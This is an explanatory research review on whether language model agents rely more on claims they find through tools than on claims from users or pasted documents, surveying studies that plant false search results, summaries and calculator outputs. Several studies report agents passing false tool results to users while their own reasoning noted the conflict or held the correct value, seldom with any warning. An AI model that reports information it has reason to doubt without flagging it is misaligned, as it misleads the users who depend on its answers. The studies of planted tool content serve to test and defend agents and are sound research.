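# Do language model agents trust information more when they seem to discover it themselves?

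## How information reaches a language model agent

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer questions from what it learned in training, but that knowledge has gaps and stops at some date, so developers connect models to search engines, databases and code interpreters. A language model agent is a model that uses such tools in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result, and then calls another or answers.

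Much of what an agent tells its user rests on text that arrived during the conversation. The user may have stated a claim or provided a document containing it, a search may have returned it, or the agent may have come across it on a page it opened for another purpose. A claim's route is the way it reaches the model. The question is whether the route changes how much an agent relies on the same claim, and in particular whether agents rely on it more when they seem to have found it themselves.

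### The conversation as a list of messages

An agent reads a single running record, and developers train chat models on records in a fixed form. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines this form as a list of messages, each with some content and a role that marks where the content came from. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from a program such as a search engine. (Many other systems combine the first two into a single system message.) OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revision in October 2026 that regrouped the guidance under five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar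 in philosophy and practice.

A system or developer message lists the available tools and explains how to call each one. To use a tool, the model writes an assistant message addressed to it, such as a search query. The application, which is ordinary software, runs the search and adds the results to the record as a new tool message. It then passes the whole record back to the model. This loop repeats until the model marks a message as its last. A tool result is the text in a tool message, and its format distinguishes it from anything the user wrote.

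Retrieved documents can also enter the prompt without a tool call. In retrieval-augmented generation, the application searches first, pastes the passages it finds into the prompt, often under a heading such as "Context:", and then runs the model. OpenAI describes the user role as holding input from end users but also as a "catch-all" for data that a developer wants to provide. A pasted encyclopedia entry and the user's own hunch can therefore appear under the same role, distinguished only by their wording.

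A message's role also determines how much authority its instructions have. OpenAI ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and gives tool messages and quoted text no authority. An agent should therefore ignore a command it reads on a web page, but it may still be right to accept the date of a treaty from the same page. Because the ranking covers only instructions, the low rank of tool results does not predict how much a model will trust the information in them.

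### One claim by four routes

Take an invented claim, that the Alder Street bridge opened in 1932. The table describes four short records in which an agent meets it.

| Route | What the record holds, in order |
|---|---|
| Asserted by the user | A user message: "When did the Alder Street bridge open? I believe it opened in 1932." |
| Supplied in a document | A user message with the question, then "Context:" and a passage with the sentence "The Alder Street bridge opened in 1932." |
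| Returned by a search | A user message with the bare question. An assistant message that calls the search tool with the query "Alder Street bridge opening date". A tool message: "The Alder Street bridge opened in 1932." |
| Come upon incidentally | A user message asking who designed the Alder Street library. An assistant message that searches for the architect. A tool message about the library, with the remark that it stands beside a bridge that opened in 1932. Later, a user message asking when the bridge opened. |

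The year is the same in every row, but the rows differ in more than the route. The user's version includes "I believe". In the search record, the model's own query comes between the question and the claim. In the library record, the claim appears before anyone has asked about the bridge, so nobody offered it as an answer to that question, which might matter to a reader who wonders about motives. The routes also overlap in practice. A user can report a search ("I looked it up and it was 1932"), and a search can return a stranger's opinion from a forum.

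### Why the discovery is only apparent

Unlike a person, who remembers looking something up, a model has only the record. Its next words depend on that text, plus some randomness in how the software picks words. If two records are identical, the model's chances of giving each answer are identical too, even if a search engine produced the tool message in one and a researcher typed it into the other.

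Researchers can easily write an agent's apparent search themselves, including the decision to search, the query and the result. The application sets the role of each message, which the model cannot change, and OpenAI also lets developers send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used a minimal version of this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions and a tool named lookup_answer, which was described as looking up the answer to the current question. They forced the models to call it with the question's identifier as the only input. The tool returned a wrong option that they had chosen beforehand, rather than the result of a search.

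In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. The agents decided for themselves to search and wrote their own queries to a real search service. Before an agent saw the top five results, a second language model rewrote the relevant passages to support a wrong answer chosen in advance, but left the web domains and unrelated results unchanged. For example, an agent looking for the current German chancellor might read results naming Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

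Some models write hidden reasoning before they act, and developers who use OpenAI's models may never receive it. A researcher who writes a record of a search by hand then has to leave that reasoning out, so the record may look slightly unlike anything the model would have produced. An invented search could therefore affect a model differently from a real one. That difference would still come from the text, since the model has no other trace of having searched.

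### Measuring reliance

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes parametric knowledge as information about the world that a model stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model can use this knowledge to answer questions without outside information in the conversation. A knowledge conflict arises when something in the conversation contradicts parametric knowledge or other information in the same conversation.

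Researchers deliberately give a model information that conflicts with the answer it would give on its own, because when the two agree, they can't tell which one the answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives the simplest example. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether the document it is given supports that answer or is irrelevant, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the document. Careful researchers therefore first ask each question with no outside information, and then add a claim that differs from the model's answer.

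Two rates follow from this.

- The adoption rate is how often a model's final answer uses the planted claim, out of the cases in which the model saw that claim.
- The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly when it has no outside information.

A high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault, because people give agents search tools to supply information the model lacks. The override rate is more informative. Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in at least two of three attempts without tools. When the search results contained plausible wrong answers, the 14 models had a mean adoption rate of 68.0% and a mean override rate of 56.4%. Some of this overriding may be reasonable, because about a third of the questions concerned fast-changing facts, and a model has little way to check whether its training is still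 up to date. But the override rate was above 50% even for facts that never change.

Sycophancy means giving a user's stated view more weight than the support offered for it warrants. Epistemic vigilance, a term from the study of human communication, means judging a source's competence and motives, and how plausible its claim is, before believing the claim.

How much weight a claim deserves is a separate question from whether it is true. Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support the model had at the time, because the model has no access to the answer key. A model can reach a wrong answer from good evidence or guess the right one without support. An agent that adopts a planted falsehood has been misled, but by that standard it has not necessarily reasoned badly.

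### How much trust a source earns

Probability theory gives a benchmark for how much a source's assertion should raise belief in a claim. Suppose a claim has a 0.2 probability of being true before any source asserts it (its prior probability). A source then asserts it, and that source is right 90% of the time, whether such claims are true or false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 would be true, and the source would affirm 180 of them. It would also wrongly affirm 80 of the 800 false ones. So 180 of its 260 affirmations would be true, which raises the probability of the claim to about 0.69.

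A source that is right 60% of the time affirms 120 of the true claims and 320 of the false ones, so the probability that a claim it affirms is true is 120 out of 440, or about 0.27.

In odds, the prior is 1 to 4; the better source multiplies it by 9 and the weaker one by 1.5. (A Bayesian reasoner carries the prior into this sum at full strength, which is what a prior weight of 1 means.)

An agent that gives a claim a probability of 0.69 after a search result, but only 0.27 after a user's remark, has therefore made no error, provided that search results of that kind are right 90% of the time and users 60%. Unequal trust is a bias when the agent gives equally reliable information different weight depending on how it arrives. For example, suppose a source that is right 60% of the time moves the agent to 0.27 when the user passes on its sentence, and to 0.69 when the same sentence comes back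 as a tool result. The difference of 0.42 is then due entirely to how the sentence reached the agent.

A model seldom has a numerical estimate of how reliable a source is. If the tool results in its training were mostly correct, it is reasonable for the model to favor tool results when it has no other evidence of reliability, and an experimenter who plants false ones breaks a pattern that usually holds. A study that doesn't control for reliability can show that a model gives sources different weight, but that difference may or may not be a bias.

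Experimenters can state a source's reliability in the prompt. In a test separate from the lookup tool, Shapira and colleagues described a source as right 20, 50 or 90% of the time. What these figures imply depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, an answer from a source that is right 20% of the time is evidence for the opposite answer. On a question with ten options, a blind guesser is right 10% of the time, so the same source gives modest support to the answer it picks. If its mistakes fall evenly on the other nine options, a prior probability of 0.2 for that answer rises to 0.36.

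### The ideal experiment

The cleanest test would vary only how a claim reaches the agent and hold the claim's content, wording, position and stated reliability fixed, but each of these is easy to get wrong.

The wording of a claim can affect whether a model accepts it, even when the source stays the same. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a user who gives a wrong number as "my calculator showed" with one who gives the same number as "I believe the answer is". All nine models adopted the number less often with the second wording. A study that compares a tool's flat statement with a user's "I think" therefore changes both the source and the wording, so its result can't be attributed to the source alone.

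Position is harder to control, because a tool result has to come after a call, while a user's claim usually sits in the same message as the question. The problem is manageable when comparing users with documents. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote both kinds of claim from matched templates, so that the claims differed mainly in attribution. They asked every question once with no claim attached, and when a prompt included both a user's claim and a document's, they tested both orders. Earlier work had mostly tested a model's knowledge against either documents (research on knowledge conflict) or users (research on sycophancy), which gave no direct comparison between the two.

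Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions, then relabelled the answer options and asked again. It scored 39 both times, but 11 answers changed, including five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. When they repeated the original prompt exactly, four answers changed. An experiment on routes needs such repeats to measure how much answers change by chance, and it has to track individual answers as well as totals. To test the effect of naming an answer's supposed author, Satla and Nagaraj compared only prompts that were byte-for-byte identical apart from the line naming the author, which is about as strict as wording control can get.

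Giving an agent tools also changes the structure of the episode. Yang and colleagues compared search results that an agent fetched itself with results placed after "Here's what I found online:" in a user's message or under a "Context:" heading. When the agent fetched the results, it wrote its own queries and could search again if something looked odd. In the other two conditions, it had no tools. They acknowledge that tool access and the structure of the interaction differ along with the presentation. A stricter design would give the agent a search tool in every condition. When the user is meant to be the source, the agent's search would return nothing useful and the user's next message would contain the claim.

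The remaining factor is the agent's own decision to search. An agent that searches when it is unsure will find claims mostly on questions where almost any claim would sway it, and this alone could make found claims look more persuasive. An experiment can control for this by using the same questions in every condition. The agent first searches freely, and the experimenter saves the text it receives. The experimenter then presents that text again, word for word, as the result of a forced search call with a stock query, as a pasted document, and as the user's own statement. The difference in persuasion between the free search and the forced call estimates the effect of the agent's choice, which acts through the query and reasoning left in the record. The difference between the forced call and the document estimates the effect of the tool-result format, and the difference between the document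 and the user's statement estimates the effect of the named source.

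## Claims attributed to documents and claims attributed to users

A researcher can test the effect of a claim's stated source by changing a few words, for example from "I think" to "documents say". For several years, researchers studying knowledge conflicts rarely did this, and the passages they gave to models usually had no stated author.

### Outside information as one source

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) established the standard form of this problem in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions paired with passages containing the answer, and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". A model trained on news questions gave the memorized answer up to 75% of the time, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones.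 Longpre and colleagues considered this a fault because they expected the systems to answer from the passage.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that much of this stubbornness came from the crude edits. If an editor replaces Washington, D.C. with London in a sentence about the American capital, the text still mentions the Washington Monument, which reveals the change. The researchers instead had ChatGPT write a complete, coherent passage for each false answer. When two such passages were the only evidence, GPT-4 stuck with its own answer on about 9% of questions about well-known and obscure entities. With one passage supporting its own answer and one supporting the false answer, it did so on 65%. Models also tended to pick the answer that more passages supported.

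A model can pass a test made up only of false passages by ignoring everything it reads. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) avoids this problem by pairing 1,294 questions, on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, with documents that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both gave its answer about 90% of the time. Models followed the document less often the further its answer was from their own.

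All of these experiments treated outside information as a single source, and some recent work still does. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle contradictory documents, treats every document equally and lists this as a limitation.

Research on how models treat sources began with authorship. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models credited their answers more often to documents labeled "human-written", even when a language model had written the text. By 2026 several groups were varying the source directly, and one included both users and documents as sources in the same prompts.

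### The three-source experiment

Li and colleagues tested 27 models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, eight versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, and 17 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They used questions from two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA (1,221 questions about everyday life) and GSM8K (1,319 grade-school mathematics problems).

Each question appeared in 13 prompts. One contained only the question. Four added a single right or wrong assertion from either the user or a document. The other eight added an assertion from each, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders. The wrong assertions were tempting because they repeated the model's own mistake if it had missed the question without help, and otherwise named the wrong option it had rated most likely.

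One question is where a revolving door serves as a security measure. The right answer is written as "The answer is bank, I assume" when attributed to the user and "The answer is bank, documents say" when attributed to a document. A second, longer style puts the answer in a full sentence about revolving doors, ending with "from what I recall" for the user or "according to recent findings" for the document.

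To compare the influence of the sources, Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model and dataset. It predicts the odds of a right answer, meaning the probability p of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·Known + b₂·User + b₃·UserRight + b₄·Doc + b₅·DocRight

Each variable is 1 or 0. Known is 1 if the model answers the question correctly on its own. User is 1 if the prompt contains a user assertion, and UserRight is 1 if that assertion is correct. Doc and DocRight are defined the same way for documents.

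The left side is a logarithm, so adding a term on the right multiplies the odds. A correct user assertion adds b₂ + b₃, which multiplies the odds by e^(b₂ + b₃). This factor is the user's odds ratio. The document's odds ratio is e^(b₄ + b₅). Dividing the user's odds ratio by the document's gives the user-to-document ratio, which is below 1 when documents have more influence.

For GPT-4o-mini on CommonsenseQA, the odds ratio is 12.13 for user assertions and 18.36 for document assertions, which gives a user-to-document ratio of 0.66. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly without help, or odds of 0.25. A correct assertion from the user raises the odds to about 3.03, a 75% chance, and one from a document raises them to 4.59, an 82% chance. In this example, the ratio of 0.66 amounts to a difference of only seven percentage points.

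These are some of the results on CommonsenseQA. "Own knowledge" is the odds ratio for questions that the model can answer unaided.

| Model | Own knowledge | User | Document | User-to-document ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.82 | 12.13 | 18.36 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 69.95 | 7.88 | 10.53 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B, before post-training | 14.35 | 12.92 | 10.58 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, after post-training | 17.33 | 6.99 | 8.09 | 0.86 |
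| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 17.44 | 11.37 | 22.46 | 0.51 |

Of the 54 model-dataset pairs, 39 had a ratio below 1. The ratios averaged 0.895 and ranged from 0.43 for a small Qwen3 model with reasoning to 1.55 for a Llama model.

That Llama model had not yet gone through post-training, the stage of training that turns a text-continuing program into an assistant. The average Llama ratio fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 after it, a shift from leaning towards users to leaning towards documents. Qwen3's ratio also fell, from 0.95 to 0.84. These changes are a little surprising if one expects training on human approval to make models defer to users. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources, but they didn't test that explanation.

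The ratio compares only how much correct assertions help, but the danger for an agent lies mostly in false ones. Li and colleagues separately measured resistance, the share of questions on which a model kept its right answer when given a wrong assertion. They report, for example, 41% against users and 31% against documents. The models therefore lean towards documents here too, but their resistance is poor in both cases. The same models accepted correct assertions on 78% to 90% of the questions they had missed.

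Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of the correct assertions but resists fewer than half of the wrong ones. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable, depending on the dataset and the source. Telling one Qwen3 model to use only its own knowledge raised the rate at which it kept its correct answer from 45% to 57%. Li and colleagues also tried further training to help models tell correct assertions from wrong ones. For most of these models, believing nearly every source is a bigger problem than preferring documents.

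### How firm the preference is

Two other results make the preference for documents look less solid. The first is that whichever source was closer to the question had more influence. On CommonsenseQA, when the document's assertion came first and the user's came second, right before the question, the median share of influence was 29.1% for the user and 21.7% for the document. In the opposite order, it was 19.9% for the user and 35.8% for the document. GSM8K showed the same reversal. Averaging the two orders leaves a preference for documents.

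A tool result normally arrives after the user's message. If the tendency to favor later claims carries over to longer records, a claim that an agent finds will have an advantage from its position alone.

The other weakness is that the preference depends on how the assertions are worded. The average ratio was 0.85 on CommonsenseQA and 0.84 on GSM8K with the short assertions, but 0.97 and 0.99 with the longer, more natural ones, which is close to no preference. Li and colleagues conclude that a natural and relevant sentence is more persuasive and hides the cue about its source.

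Some of the apparent preference for documents may instead be a preference for claims that are worded more confidently or come from more than one source. In the short CommonsenseQA templates, the user can only "think", "believe", "suppose", "reckon" or "assume", while documents can "state", "note" or "say". Many templates also set several documents against one person. The longer templates narrow the gap in confidence by letting the user speak from experience ("I've seen", "I've noticed").

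The preference also seems weaker when a model can work out the answer itself. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering had ratios between 0.43 and 0.76 on CommonsenseQA, but between 0.95 and 1.13 on the mathematics problems, most of which they could solve without help.

### Governments, newspapers and strangers

The label "document" doesn't identify a source, whereas the pages a search engine returns come from particular places. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which kinds of source models favor when two sources disagree. They gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The two tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. Because the facts were invented, the models couldn't answer from memory. The sources were invented too, so the models couldn't rely on the reputation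 of a real newspaper.

They measure preference for a source by how much an answer's probability changes when the source names appear. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.60 when that answer's table is attributed to a government agency and the other table to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. Each pair appeared in both orders.

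The models preferred claims from government agencies most, then those from newspapers, and those from private individuals and social media users least. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a claim with any of these sources to one with the note "No source available". The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

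Repetition overturned the ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from different social media users, and every model switched to the social media version. The models also switched when the table appeared twice under the same user's name, but they stayed with the government when both users' names appeared above a single table. They were responding to repeated text, and the number of witnesses hardly mattered, although a second witness could be a sensible reason to switch. An instruction to weigh credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. This is a practical weakness for a searching agent, because websites copy from one another.

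Real names have similar effects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of items that had the same meaning but were attributed to different news outlets, journals or shops, and asked which was better. The rankings depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% for papers on computer vision. The models seem to know what each source is competent at, which is part of epistemic vigilance.

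Some of the models' source preferences were harder to justify. Khan and colleagues also used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with three articles per event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favor any source did little to reduce their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes strengthened it.

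Models' statements about whom they trust also don't reliably match their answers. Schuster and colleagues asked models which source in a pair they trusted more, across 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 of them, the stated preference was stronger than the preference shown in the model's answers, and in 38 the two preferences favored opposite sources.

Users can also cite other people's answers. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) had the user report what others had answered, in the form "I asked 9 domain experts the same question". The reported answers were right half the time, regardless of the source named. On a reading test, four models followed nine wrong experts in 36.5% of cases and nine wrong language models in 16.0%. Friends had about as little influence as language models. Every answer was reported in the user's message, yet wrong answers had more than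 twice as much influence when attributed to experts as when attributed to language models. A user's "I think" may therefore carry less weight than a document because it comes without credentials, rather than because it comes from the user.

### Source names in a real search

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave the model its material. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), 12 agents wrote their own queries and chose products, hotels or research papers from the results. Several of the models were recent, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A separate language model, which couldn't see the source names, judged which of the user's requirements each item met.

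All the agents favored some websites over others. The most striking figures come from pairs where one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. Agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favored site and the better item came from a disfavored one, but 2% of the time when the sites were reversed.

We can't attribute all of that gap to the source name, because real items differ in ways that a list of requirements misses. Song and colleagues therefore took pairs of items that met the same requirements and swapped only the displayed sources. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the same product 27 percentage points more often when it appeared under a favored site's name, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so 38.5 points more often. The effects were smaller for hotels and papers, at 13 to 20 points for these two models.

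They also showed how such a preference can arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and placed the name of an invented shop on the better one in 80% of the examples. The models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when the products were equally good. When the shop's name was on the better product in only half of the examples, the models developed no preference. A general preference for documents could arise in the same way if documents in the training data were right more often than users' remarks, but nobody in these studies traced it to that cause.

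The names influenced agents more when information was missing. Some product descriptions left out the price, and agents justified their choice by assuming that a favored shop was cheap. Adding the same price to both descriptions weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points.

The source often matters less when a model can check the content for itself. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged logical fallacies in online comments about equally well whether the label named a human or an AI as the writer. The labels swayed the study's 505 human participants more easily. Satla and Nagaraj found that models rated an answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale if the prompt credited it to the model itself rather than to another model. But when asked to correct wrong answers, all 34 model versions in the matched comparison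 corrected every one under either label, so a small preference in ratings need not change a model's answer. Bajaj and Tiganj's results with experts are a counterexample, since the models in their reading test had a passage to check against. However, those models could reply only yes or no.

### From a document label to a discovery

Li and colleagues varied only the source named for each assertion, not how it reached the model. Both assertions appeared in the user's message, above the question, and the "document" was a phrase such as "documents say". The prompts contained no search call or tool message, so the results are not evidence that agents trust what they find over what people tell them.

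The result is still relevant to discovery, because what an agent finds usually looks like a document. An agent that trusts documents more than users would give found claims some extra weight even if the search had no effect of its own. Going by the average ratio, that extra weight is small, and careful wording nearly removes it. A large gap between claims an agent finds and claims it is told would need another cause, so experiments with real tool calls are also needed.

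The preference is not clearly an error, either. Li and colleagues set up their test so that users and documents were right equally often, but each question stood alone, so a model could not learn this and had to rely on how reliable such sources usually are. By contrast, printing the same table twice adds no evidence, whatever one assumes about the sources.

All of this evidence comes from models well behind today's leading systems. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, and the models Schuster and colleagues tested are of similar age and mostly smaller. There is little reason to assume that the preferences fade as models improve, since Khan and colleagues found them stronger in larger models, and Song and colleagues found them stronger in newer Qwen and Llama models. But those comparisons concern websites and publishers, and none of these studies measured the gap between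 users and documents in a current model.

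## Tool results compared with the same text given directly

To test the effect of the tool-result format, researchers have to compare a claim in a tool message with the same claim elsewhere in the transcript. Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind. The format made almost no difference for web search but seemed to make a very large one for arithmetic.

### False results from three tools

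Yang and colleagues gave their 14 models three tools, each for a different kind of task. In one task, an agent could search the web. In another, it could hand its reading to a sub-agent (another language model that reports back), and in the third, it could write a Python program for a code executor to run. The researchers always started from a correct result and altered only the part relevant to the answer.

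The 418 search questions came from FreshQA, a dataset that sorts facts by how quickly they change. The researchers planted plausible wrong answers, invented names (such as "Teslan Fengrave") and answers to unrelated questions in the search results. For example, a result might give "11" as the name of the German chancellor.

The sub-agent task was to summarize three documents from a pool of 45 scientific papers and nineteenth-century novels. The agent received a five-sentence summary of each document, but not its text. In some summaries, a false claim replaced a main one. For example, one summary described the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as using convolution instead of attention, the mechanism it is known for. In others, the false claim appeared alongside the true ones.

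The 300 arithmetic problems each involved one operation, such as multiplication or a logarithm. The agent's program really ran, but software then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a preset factor. The factor was between 1.01 and 2 for small errors and between 2 and 101 for large ones. Half of the results also had the wrong sign.

| Tool | What the false result contained | Adoption rate | Override rate |
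|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | An invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | The answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim in place of a main one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | An extra false claim | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | A small error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | A large error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

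The models did judge plausibility. They rejected most of the unrelated answers, and they adopted small arithmetic errors 56.3% of the time, but only 14.7% when the sign was also wrong. However, they also gave up correct answers. Without a tool, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but with one, several switched to Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but adopted the executor's small errors on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

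Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models gave the user a false number from the executor, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false result included a warning to the user, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B.

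Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the plausible wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%. Several remedies, such as instructions to verify, lowered adoption modestly.

In a further test, a sub-agent read a long document that the agent couldn't see, and reported on it so that the agent could answer a four-choice question. Agents adopted the false claim in 94.7% of cases, but they had little other information. The override rate of 91.9% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models' unaided accuracy was only 40% on four options, so many of the answers that counted as known were probably lucky guesses.

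### The same falsehoods without a tool

A model might believe the same text wherever it appears, so these figures don't show that the tool-result format is to blame. Yang and colleagues addressed this by comparing tool results with the same text given by a user or under a "Context:" heading. They used the plausible falsehoods and tested six of the models with all three tools.

| Material | Measure | Tool result | From the user | Under "Context:" |
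|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | Adoption | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Search results | Override | 66.7% | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| Sub-agent's summaries | Adoption | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Sub-agent's summaries | Override | 26.0% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Executor's numbers | Adoption | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Executor's numbers | Override | 39.4% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The agents did not trust search results more when they fetched them themselves than when a user pasted them in. On the same questions, adoption was 1.6 percentage points higher with the user's version, a difference that could be chance (95% interval −1.2 to +4.3). The "Context:" heading raised adoption by 6.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The sub-agent's summaries showed no reliable difference.

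The average results varied by model. Gemma 4 31B adopted false search results 17 points more often when they came from the user than when they came from the tool, while GPT-OSS-20B did so 7 points less often. For the other four models, the two rates were within about 2 points of each other.

The three conditions did not all use the same search text. An agent with the tool read results for its own queries, while the user's version and the "Context:" version both contained the same five results, which the researchers had retrieved by searching for the question itself. They also planted the same wrong answer in every result page an agent fetched, so an agent that searched again to check would find apparent confirmation. This should have favored the tool, so the lack of a tool advantage is more convincing.

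The user in this experiment also only pasted in material, which kept its titles and snippets and still looked like web pages. An agent could trust that material as much as its own search results and still give little weight to a user's unsupported opinion.

### Why arithmetic came out differently

The executor's numbers had almost no influence once the tool was removed. Adoption fell by 19 to 59 points in five of the six models, and the sixth, Muse, had adopted few of the numbers even with the tool. Several other things changed along with the format, so the drop is not clear evidence of blind faith in tools.

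One is how easily the model could tell where the text came from. A pasted search result still looks like a search result, and the sub-agent's summaries came with the explanation that the user had asked someone to look into the documents. The arithmetic prompt gave only a number, without the program that had produced it. A number from a Python interpreter is almost always right, but one that a user states without explanation could come from anywhere. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found a milder version of this when its users mentioned a calculator.

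Another difference is whether the model does the calculation itself. The six models were right about 97% of the time when the user supplied the correct number and about 86% of the time when they had no number, so they didn't ignore the user. But they rarely adopted the user's number when it was wrong. Most likely, they worked out the problem themselves and used the number only if it roughly agreed with their answer. An agent with a code executor leaves the calculation to the program, and may have nothing to compare the output with unless it repeats the calculation.

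The instructions differed too. The system prompt for the code executor included "Use the tool to solve the problem," while the prompts for search and the sub-agent only described the tool. For arithmetic without a tool, the prompt was "Solve the problem yourself." Yang and colleagues report using the no-tool prompt with the user's search results, but they don't specify which prompt accompanied the user's numbers. If it was again the no-tool prompt, the model was told to use the tool in one group of runs and to solve the problem itself in the other. That could produce much of the gap without any difference in trust.

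The reasoning of the two Qwen models fits this account. A model that writes down the correct value and then reports the tool's value may have interpreted its task as reporting the tool's output. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker, because summaries of the reasoning of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano mentioned a conflict in only 4% and 14% of such cases. These models may have trusted the executor's output, or the summaries may have left out any doubts.

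Muse adopted only 4.9% of the executor's small errors, and it warned the user in about half of the search runs in which it adopted a false answer. This resistance might come from its training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the model's technical report, describes training examples in which a security notice surrounds the output of external tools and marks it as untrusted. Nobody has tested whether these notices caused the resistance. They didn't make Muse distrust tools in general, since it still adopted 67.7% of the plausible false answers from search.

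Yang and colleagues' caution about tool access and the structure of the interaction therefore matters most for arithmetic. The 38-point gap between tool and user there is between doing a calculation with a program and receiving a bare number. These conditions differ in more than the tool-result format, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the format.

### Three studies of Claude Opus 5

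Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, for the color code of an item with a meaningless name. The codes were arbitrary, so the model could learn them only from what it read. The model could answer AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN, and the instructions reserved ABSTAIN for cases where the conversation gave too little basis for a choice.

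Bronder wrote each conversation in advance, as five messages:

1. A user message named the item and asked for a particular record.
2. An assistant message called a retrieval tool.
3. A tool result returned a record.
4. A second assistant message stated the code of some item.
5. A user message asked for the code of the target item.

In one version, the tool result gave a wrong code for the target item, and in the other, the assistant's statement did. Each time, the other source concerned a different item. This compares a tool result with the model's own apparent earlier remark, and the user never asserts a code.

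In the exploratory study on August 9, 2026, Claude gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the code came from the tool result, and in none of the 22 usable trials when it came from the assistant's statement. In two more trials with the assistant's statement, Claude tried to call a tool instead of answering. When no message gave a code for the target item, Claude abstained every time.

In other trials the planted code was correct, and Claude used it in 11 of 12 cases when it came from the tool result but in none of 12 when it came from the assistant. Claude abstained whether the assistant's statement was true or false, so it was not disregarding the statement because it had detected a falsehood.

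Bronder also tried a tool result with ten extra metadata fields, including one that marked the record as unchecked. Claude adopted the wrong code from it in 15 of 24 trials, about as often as before, but its use of correct codes fell to 3 of 12. The samples are small and all ten fields were added at once, but the results don't support the idea that such a label makes a model better at telling correct codes from wrong ones.

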